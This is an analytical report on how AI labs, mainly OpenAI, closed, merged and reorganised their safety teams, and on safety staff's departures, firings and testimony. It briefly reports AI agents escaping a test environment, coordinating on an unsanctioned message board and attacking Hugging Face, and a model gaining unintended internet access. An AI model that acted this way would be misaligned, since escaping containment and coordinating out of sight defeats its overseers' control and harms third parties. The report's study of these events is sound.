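The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that the team never got close to the promised 20%. Executives also routinely refused its requests for extra chips between the quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's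 request for comment. Two years later, the New Yorker put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise meant, and one of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team. It could have meant 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 in each of four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest of the 20% in the fourth. The first reading gives the team four times as much compute in total as either of the others. An allocation of 1% to 2% in the first year falls far short of the first two readings but fits the third.

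If the New Yorker's 1% to 2% is a share of total compute that had doubled since July 2023, it equals 2% to 4% of the original total, not so far below the 5% reading. But OpenAI closed the team before it could make up any shortfall with a large allocation in the fourth year. If OpenAI meant to honour the pledge, it could also have told the team which reading was right.

The refused requests are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on how anyone interprets the announcement. They would be stronger evidence if we knew how often OpenAI refused requests from its other research teams, which presumably also wanted more chips than they got.

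Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five people said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman, the CEO. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, the team's budget depended on one executive's standing, and a written allocation might have protected it. The other account is worse for OpenAI because it suggests the company never budgeted for what it had announced.

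Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike's public criticism by saying that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes. They also described a shift toward testing models under development and away from theory about how to make future ones safe. Fortune (2024) reported that within ten days of closing the team, OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee and given it 90 days to review the company's safeguards.

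OpenAI continued alignment research after it closed its Superalignment team. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes "roon", a pseudonymous OpenAI employee on the alignment team, who says the team is one of the largest at the company and has some of the most compute. It looks for deceptive behaviour in models and supervises their written reasoning, which roon considers as relevant to extreme risks as anything Superalignment did. Mowshowitz accepts that the work is worthwhile but regards most of it as ordinary alignment for present models, which might or might not help with much more capable ones. Counting teams cannot settle this disagreement about research strategy, but roon's account is evidence against the claim that OpenAI gave up on alignment when it closed Superalignment.

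### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most things. OpenAI closed the team in October 2024 as its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage said that part of the work would go to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Fortune (2024) noted that he did not specify what would happen to the rest of the staff. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, later testified in court that OpenAI had let members look for other jobs inside the company. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, Campbell saw none that offered the same kind of work, and left. So when a company says that other teams have absorbed a group, it may have let the members look for other jobs there without preserving the group's mandate.

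OpenAI's Mission Alignment team was even smaller. Altman announced it in September 2024, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that by February 2026 the company had closed it and moved all seven employees elsewhere. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned five months later.

Reports of the closure differ on what the team was for. Platformer describes a group that promoted OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes the company on keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds more like technical research. If Platformer's description is closer, the closure is weak evidence of how carefully OpenAI tested its models. Neither team appears to have had a formal role in approving releases.

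### Safety moves under research

In early July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving. His teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. In a memo explaining the change, seen by Zeff (2026, *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that faster training and more frequent model releases had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety". Chen told Wired that safety staff would get an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

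Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Safety probably already reported to Chen by spring 2026. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* attributes that claim to The Information, but Intelligibberish is a minor site and its account is second-hand.

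Chen's reason for the merger is sensible but also worrying. If releases come faster, safety staff need to hear about problems sooner, but they also have less time to investigate. The executive who would have to slow a project down is now responsible for finishing it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of pay, it is better to divide such jobs between two people when only one of the tasks is easy to measure. Glaese's background in alignment may make up for some of this, but the next person in the job may not have the same background.

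### Was Preparedness disbanded?

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, had unsettled leadership from early on. The company moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role in spring 2025 to become what he called an intern on a healthcare project. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cited a spokesperson who said that the company now distributed preparedness work across several teams and that the Safety Advisory Group oversaw all of the governance.

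In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to existing groups. The timing looked bad because OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment in July to break into Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

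An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its earlier article and said Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness, which it understood to be the only change. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) says the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

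In both accounts, senior staff are in charge of separate risks, and in neither did the work stop. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The argument is therefore about whether specialists without their own head of preparedness are still a team. OpenAI can point out that the leads share a boss. Its critics can answer that this boss also runs the rest of safety and, under the July arrangement, reports to the person who runs research.

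In its 2025 statement, OpenAI had already described the work as distributed, sixteen months before the Financial Times reported its distribution as news. But between the two, Zico Kolter, the board member who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, listed a preparedness team among OpenAI's safety groups while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. OpenAI may have rebuilt the team and then divided it again, or little may have changed in either year apart from the person in charge. To decide between these explanations, it would help to know whether anyone still compares the risks across subjects before a release, and whether that person can take a disagreement to someone above the research managers.

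Brockman defended the restructuring by saying it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Calcalist also cited a Financial Times account of frustration and burnout among staff after a series of changes and departures. Those reports cover the company generally, so they don't show whether safety staff were more burned out than staff in other roles.

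### The other labs

OpenAI dominates this record partly because outsiders have had unusual access to it. Officials and former employees testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, and the New Yorker obtained internal memos. Another lab might have a shorter list of safety team closures only because fewer people were looking.

Wired reported in January 2024 that Google had split up its Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed projects against the company's AI principles. Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment researchers, on the other hand, wrote in August 2024 that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. These are the team's own figures, and a growing team can still be ignored, but it had not been disbanded as OpenAI's Superalignment team had.

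Anthropic was founded by people who had left OpenAI, several of whom had worked on safety there. In March 2026 it announced that three research teams, including the one that tests models for dangerous abilities, would become part of a new Anthropic Institute led by Jack Clark, one of its founders. This is also a reorganisation of safety staff, and as at OpenAI, the announcement is a poor guide to the balance of power inside the company.

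Meta made further cuts after 2023, and The New York Times reported in October 2025 that they included employees who monitored risks to users' privacy. The evidence for xAI, Musk's own lab, is more anecdotal. In February 2026, The Verge quoted a former employee who called safety there "a dead org", but the remark does not include the team's size, mandate or closing date.

For all these labs, the record is thinnest on money. Superalignment is the only closed team discussed here with a reported share of compute. For the others, we know the headcount at best, and a team of 50 with no chips may be able to do less than a team of ten with plenty.

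### When safety concerns delayed something

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed their own products in 2026, which they presumably would not have done if they had stopped listening to their safety staff.

The first OpenAI case involves an internal model built to work for long periods without supervision. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used those failures to build better tests. This reflects fairly well on the company, because few outsiders would have noticed if it had kept using the model.

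The August pause was much bigger. Besides the controls on Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Staff used the time to attack and strengthen the systems in which models train. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that safety and alignment research was the first work to move to more secure systems, and that a significant number of other jobs were still waiting.

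The safety staff may deserve credit for the pause, but OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to stop and might have done so even without a safety team. Its agents had just attacked another company in public, and it was preparing to sell shares. Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) mentions lawmakers' efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in the same weeks.

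Informal pressure from researchers could also have mattered. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and brought up how OpenAI's researchers would have reacted without one. Freedman is guessing from outside the company, but if he is right, the staff had power because they were hard to replace. They would lose some of it if rival labs stopped hiring or AI systems took over more of their work.

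The August changes gave staff more control over individual jobs through the 30-minute rule for clearing alarms. But Fortune (2026) lists security and research teams alongside safety staff as the people who must call the halt, so safety staff share that power with the researchers whose run would be stopped.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the trigger was a research model that had gained limited internet access. Two large pauses within two months suggest that the August pause was more than a gesture. Both followed a model exceeding its intended limits, which fits the theory that safety teams gain authority after accidents. The pauses are weaker evidence that a worried employee could stop a run before anything had gone wrong.

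On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.) Amodei wanted the time for security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also held back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research.

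Six weeks is a real setback for a company racing its rivals, but the delay may not benefit the world much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay is also mainly evidence about the CEO, Amodei, because he announced it as company strategy. Safety staff may well have persuaded him, or he may have needed no persuading. In either case, it doesn't show what happens when safety staff want a delay and the CEO doesn't, which is the real test of stop authority. None of the delays described here is a clear example of safety staff forcing a halt on unwilling leaders.

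### Does embedding make safety stronger?

Microsoft in 2022 and OpenAI in 2026 both defended dispersing safety work by saying it would bring that work closer to the products. A former employee complained to Obsolete that safety procedures at OpenAI were "very siloed", which made it hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. Closer integration could plausibly help with that problem.

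Comparing how often safety staff blocked something before and after the change would not show which side is right, because both predict fewer formal objections. One side expects engineers to fix problems early, and the other expects safety staff to stop speaking up.

Later failures are more informative. If the companies are right, outside testers and customers should find fewer serious problems that the lab had missed, and staff should find problems earlier in training. If the critics are right, known problems should more often survive until launch, with a record of an employee raising them and a manager settling the matter. It is also a good sign for the companies if embedded researchers are still studying dangerous behaviour a year later and haven't drifted into making the product more pleasant to use. The work should keep its compute too, since a company that values it has no reason to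 give it fewer chips after moving it.

On this evidence, OpenAI's case is mixed. Long-running internal use caught failures that formal tests had missed, which is roughly what advocates of embedding would expect. If roon is right, alignment research also kept its compute after the separate Superalignment team was gone. But the July reorganisation coincided with the worst containment failure the company had disclosed. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization" at the time. The merger was too recent to blame for the break-in with much confidence. Still, reorganising disrupts work even when the new structure is better, because people spend weeks working out who is responsible for what, and OpenAI has reorganised repeatedly.

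The pattern over time is also hard to reconcile with the argument. If OpenAI had concluded that safety works best inside research, one would expect it to integrate the teams and leave them alone. Instead it launched Superalignment with a four-year goal and closed it within a year, then created Mission Alignment four months later and closed that as well. A company that learns by trial and error might do this, but so might one that creates a team when it needs to reassure people, as the theory of decoupling predicts, and then loses interest. The launches were more public than the closures, several of which became known through the press.

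### What a list of closures leaves out

Some of OpenAI's changes to its safety teams could be part of a wider reorganisation rather than a campaign against safety. In 2026 the company also shut its Sora video app, and it lost a chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer in the same week. One source told Axios that the departures were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

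Whether closures of safety teams suggest bias against safety depends on how often the lab closes teams in general. Suppose a lab closes a quarter of all its teams every year, more or less at random, and six of its teams work on safety. Even with no bias against safety, the chance that it closes at least two of the six in a given year is about 47%. If the lab normally closed only 5% of its teams, the chance would be about 3%, and two closures would be hard to attribute to luck.

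Nobody outside OpenAI knows which of these it resembles. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a Verge post from the Musk trial, gives one of the few counts of the remaining safety staff. Kolter gave the figure and named the safety systems, preparedness, alignment and model policy teams, along with others that handle investigations. He also said that other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Two hundred is far more than the 25 or so left in Superalignment, but Superalignment was only one of several safety teams, and OpenAI has grown enormously. A useful comparison would need a 2023 count that used the same definition of safety work, and the company's total headcount in both years.

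Even a complete count of surviving teams would miss some failures. In early 2024, that count would have included OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had a few dozen people, was led by a co-founder, and was entitled to a fifth of the company's compute.

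## Testimony and headcounts: who leaves, who is dismissed and what they say

Daniel Kokotajlo was a governance researcher at OpenAI until April 2024. That August, three months after the company closed Superalignment, he estimated that about 30 employees had been working on AGI safety, meaning the long-term dangers of very capable AI, and that about 16 remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names ten people who left besides Kokotajlo, including two of the company's co-founders, so most of the roughly 14 departures are easy to check. In the reply Goldman quotes, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" was crucial, but didn't give its own count.

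### Do safety staff leave faster than other researchers?

People at AI labs change jobs often, so losing nearly half a group within a year may be less alarming than it sounds. The closest public figure for OpenAI as a whole is a 67% retention rate, from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with a database of 650 million people's careers.

TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* describes this figure as the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. In that case about 18% left each year, and at that rate a group of 30 would lose about four people in the first eight months of 2024. Fortune (2025) instead describes the group as people hired over the last two years, many of whom would have had only a few months to quit. The leaving rate would then have to be higher, and the group of 30 would be expected to lose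 seven or eight people. Kokotajlo's figure of 14 is well above both estimates.

So AGI safety staff probably left OpenAI unusually fast that year. But this was one lab, in the year its best-known safety team lost both its leaders, and people often follow a boss out. Kokotajlo is also a critic of the company, and he decided for himself who counted as working on AGI safety. SignalFire's figure covers all kinds of employees, including many whom rival labs weren't trying to poach. A fair comparison would be with OpenAI's other researchers over the same eight months, but nobody seems to have published one. The available sources don't show whether safety staff in general leave faster than other researchers.

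Newer figures don't separate out safety staff either. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies.

| Lab | Hires still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki Data) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
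| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Hires per departure can mislead, because a fast-growing lab will have a high ratio even if plenty of people quit. Zeki also estimates that OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year, and Anthropic's by 152%. If *D* people leave OpenAI in a year and 5.7*D* join, the staff grows by 4.7*D*. Setting that equal to 97% of the starting staff makes *D* about 21% of the starting staff. The same calculation gives about 7% for Anthropic. These estimates are rough because they combine a multi-year average growth rate with one year's hiring. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also cautions that OpenAI and Anthropic are too small and too young to assess their retention well. Still, in both datasets people leave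 OpenAI faster than Anthropic whatever their job, so some of the safety researchers OpenAI lost would probably have left anyway.

Many of those who left went to Anthropic. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse. Leike and Schulman both made that move in 2024. Brandom (2026), in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, adds Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research lead, and describes Anthropic as continuing to pull alignment researchers away from OpenAI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that departures consistently lean towards safety-minded people, who go to Anthropic or start new companies, while more commercially minded people stay at OpenAI or return. Such company-wide selective attrition is plausible, but the paper gives no departure rates for either group, and a few famous moves could easily create the same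 impression.

### The reasons people give

The most common complaint is loss of influence. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he had long disagreed with its leaders about priorities and that they had "finally reached a breaking point". He said that safety had come second to "shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled to get enough compute. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes Altman and Brockman's reply that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy". In the full post, which a forum preserved as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Brockman also pointed out that OpenAI had called for international governance of AGI before such calls were popular.

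Kokotajlo told Goldman that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish. He thought the colleagues who left were "sort of individually giving up", although he could not speak for all of them. Some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

Fortune reported that staff had just nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in 2024, which gives these complaints some support. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, repeats this and adds that Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer until she left in autumn 2024, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side.

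Miles Brundage, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, was much friendlier. He said the company had increasingly limited what he could publish, and that he could do more good outside, because people tend to dismiss warnings about AI as hype "when they come from industry". Meyer suggests another possible motive. Brundage's job had once covered methods for safety testing and the governance of present-day AI, but OpenAI had hired senior people above or beside him until only AGI was left, and he was about to lose his economics researchers as well. Early employees at many fast-growing companies lose responsibilities this way, so it may have had nothing to do with safety.

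OpenAI wished Brundage well and offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for AGI, that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that people should work there anyway.

Two researchers resigned within days of each other in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, published a letter saying he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". CNN called the letter cryptic and noted that Sharma didn't say why he was leaving. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been in charge of safety or of its wider safeguards. Zoë Hitzig was much more specific, writing in an essay in The New York Times that she was leaving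 OpenAI over its plans for advertising. Users had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and Hitzig worried that advertising would give the company a reason to manipulate them.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, had worked on training models and was never on the safety staff, but he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and compared them. He wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as careful. Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Anthropic did not immediately comment, but it had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of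 speed when the two conflict.

David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, gave a broader reason in October 2026 when he told Simon in an NPR interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken" at the company.

These people describe different problems, and a lab could fix some without fixing the others. More compute might have kept Leike for a while, but it would not have addressed Hitzig's objection to a business decision. A stronger reporting line would not resolve Coxon's complaint either, because if the whole company believes it has to win a race, a safety team works under that pressure even when it reports to the board.

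### Why so few mention exhaustion or capture

Hardly anyone in this record says they were tired. Lilian Weng, who led safety work at OpenAI until late 2024, comes closest. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that she left the start-up Thinking Machines because being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health. Her reason concerned that job rather than her earlier safety work, and within days she was reportedly rejoining OpenAI.

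Burnout may be rare among safety staff. People who leave one lab and soon start a similar job at another, as Leike and Vallone did, don't seem worn out by the work itself. But resignation letters are a poor measure of burnout, because exhausted people have little reason to tell future employers about it and newspapers have little reason to print it. Kokotajlo's phrase "individually giving up" also sounds a lot like the cynical side of burnout.

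People who resign don't describe themselves as captured, so that accusation comes from others. Kokotajlo made it about the people who stayed. He said that what counts as a reasonable view inside a lab depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives, so it is unsurprising that labs conclude it would be good for humanity if they won.

Some of those who stayed don't fit that description very well. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two safety leads still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

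Marks saw more worry among senior staff, which suggests that years inside a lab don't make people complacent. Perhaps worried people get promoted, or senior staff see more alarming results. However, someone can believe that AI in general is very dangerous without judging a particular launch harshly. A reviewer could sincerely put the risk of extinction at 10% and still find, month after month, that the next model is just about safe enough. That leniency is the kind of capture that matters for releases, and public statements can't rule it out.

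### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI has also fired several people who did safety work, and each time the company and the employee have disagreed about why.

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, a reasoning researcher who had spent time in safety. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, gave leaking as the alleged reason. Aschenbrenner says, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #8*, that he wrote a memo about poor cybersecurity, shared it with the board after a major security incident, was reprimanded, and was then fired over a supposed leak that contained nothing confidential. Mowshowitz warns that this is only one side of the story. OpenAI later told The New York Times that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure.

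In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, one of its top safety executives. Beiermeister had opposed the launch of an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company said the firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

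The best-documented case is OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had worked on the same investigation, and with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to the people who monitor them. Wang managed safety programmes and had coined the term "pacing", which was later used in a staff petition for slower AI development.

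OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as adding that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose what any of the three had done.

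The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), and in social media posts. Korbak says he was told, only orally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to access it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it had not done so. The executive's messages were mixed in with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni says he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing material, and understood that senior leaders supported his work. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

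In the letter, they also deny leaking a story about Astra's reasoning being harder to monitor. They say the story hurt their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They mention rumours about a board-level memo and say OpenAI never put that allegation to them.

Both sides may be sincere. An employee can break an information rule while doing safety work in good faith, and a company with valuable secrets can't let every employee decide what to share. The main factual dispute is whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, whereas Korbak and colleagues say the investigation had no precedent and the company was writing its policies as it went along. If they are right, this was role ambiguity with unusually high stakes, because Korbak's job required him to share information with outsiders and he had no settled rule about how much. Dated copies of the policies would do much to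 resolve this, as would knowing whether OpenAI fires people on its product teams for similar lapses. Izmailov's dismissal in 2024 is slight evidence that it pursues alleged leaks outside the safety teams.

The three say that the firings have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". This could be true even if OpenAI had good reasons for the firings, because people who don't know what the offence was can't tell how to avoid it. But the three have an obvious stake in the claim, and they don't say how many colleagues they mean. They say in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition before the dismissals, which allows a rough test. If a similar petition now attracted far fewer signatures, the fear would be hard to deny.

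They asked OpenAI to publish clear rules for working with outside safety groups and to keep its 12 September promise to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. No lawsuit or public board finding seems to have followed in their case or Beiermeister's.

### What speaking up can cost

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Vox reported that month that the company's exit papers contained a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that leavers who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

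Altman said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days the company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. Kokotajlo kept his shares. Even a threat that nobody carries out can keep people quiet, so the silence of those who left before then is very weak evidence of what they thought.

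In June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former staff of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. They asked labs to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked labs not to retaliate against employees who go public when other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were of limited use because those protections focus on illegal conduct, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

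All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The complaint is reasonable, because nobody can check a general accusation. But people still bound by confidentiality agreements would have had trouble supplying the details, and the letter was largely an objection to that restriction.

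Labs can also restrict speech through publishing rules. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had toughened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, and that research exposing weaknesses in its products had become harder to publish. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. At OpenAI, the complaints go beyond safety. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes a dispute over whether the company suppressed economic research. OpenAI denied doing so and said it had expanded the work.

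The largest pressure by 2026 was probably the prospect of selling shares to the public. In an article on Coxon that September, Nolan reported that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion and that OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. An employee who holds 0.001% of a company worth $1 trillion has a stake worth $10 million. If a quarter of that stake vests each year, quitting a year early costs the employee $2.5 million. That is enough to make someone think twice about a row with management, even without a clause about criticism.

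Equity at other labs can also draw people away. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues had left partly to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. A safety researcher who moves from Google to Anthropic may therefore be motivated by principle, money or both, and may not know themselves how much each mattered.

### How much weight the testimony can bear

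People who explain their resignations in public are a small and unusual group. Kolter, the OpenAI board member, counted about 200 safety staff at the company in 2026. If they leave at the 18% a year that SignalFire's figure implies for OpenAI as a whole, about 36 leave each year, and only a few have published their reasons. The rest may have been content, but they may also have disliked publicity, wanted a reference or still held shares.

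Critics have interests too. Some have joined a rival, and others now work for campaign groups or nonprofits whose donors share their fears. Someone who has given up millions of dollars also has a motive to believe the sacrifice was necessary. But former employees who keep their vested shares may lose money if their criticism hurts the company, which makes them somewhat more believable.

By the same reasoning, Hubinger and Marks deserve more attention than most. They publicly agreed that their company's product might kill everyone while they still worked there and it was preparing for an enormous share sale. Sceptics see such warnings as a way of making the technology look all-powerful, which Coxon denied. That suspicion has some force against a chief executive on a publicity tour, but it is less convincing against Hubinger, because his admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence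 was unlikely to attract investors.

Their agreement with Coxon also suggests that leavers and stayers may not differ much about the danger. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development, and Brundage encouraged people to join OpenAI as he left. The two groups seem to disagree about where a worried person can do the most good, and a resignation doesn't show who is right.

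## Interview studies of responsible-AI staff at technology companies

Most safety staff never explain publicly why they stay or leave, but some will talk to researchers who promise them anonymity. Most of these interviews have been with staff in "responsible AI", the technology industry's term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and similar concerns. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of such work from 2019 to August 2025.

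Of these studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 people each, and 28 used surveys. Only two ran controlled experiments. The research is therefore good evidence of the problems practitioners report, but poor evidence of what would fix them. It is also weak evidence about Chinese companies, because only nine of the studies included anyone from Asia.

### What the 161 studies found

More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Teams are severely understaffed, especially in design, policy and work with users, and people in those jobs often lack job security. Teams usually have to fit their checks into the product team's timetable and budget, which may leave time for only a superficial review. Leaders tend to push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

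Many practitioners also said that colleagues avoided responsible AI work and chose projects with more resources. Resignation counts would not include this kind of selective attrition, because these colleagues stay at the company.

Deng and colleagues name understaffing as a major cause of burnout, because people do more than their formal jobs require to keep the work going. That fits the demands-resources model, but the review cites only six papers for it, far fewer than for the complaint about priorities. People's own explanations of their exhaustion also can't rule out causes outside work. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), an interview study of people who deal with AI bias, describes a different problem, which its participants called ethical fatigue. One participant was "tired of bringing up fairness when every meeting ends with KPIs and deadlines" (KPIs are the targets companies use to judge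 staff performance). Hiring more staff would not help that person much if meetings still ended that way.

The review also found improvements. Before about 2023, a company typically tested for bias because one employee cared about it or a scandal had broken. More recent studies describe regular in-house testing, specialist jobs, mandatory checklists and internal audits, and at some firms good documentation now counts towards people's performance targets. In one of the more convincing studies, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. But practitioners were still complaining about priorities in 2024 and 2025, and some feared that the new procedures were turning into box-ticking, as the theory of decoupling would predict.

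Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft is one of the companies whose practices are in question. This could have led them to emphasise progress, though their main conclusion is unflattering to the industry. A bigger problem may be that the findings of the 120 papers are not independent, because researchers read each other's work and then ask the next group of practitioners about the same difficulties.

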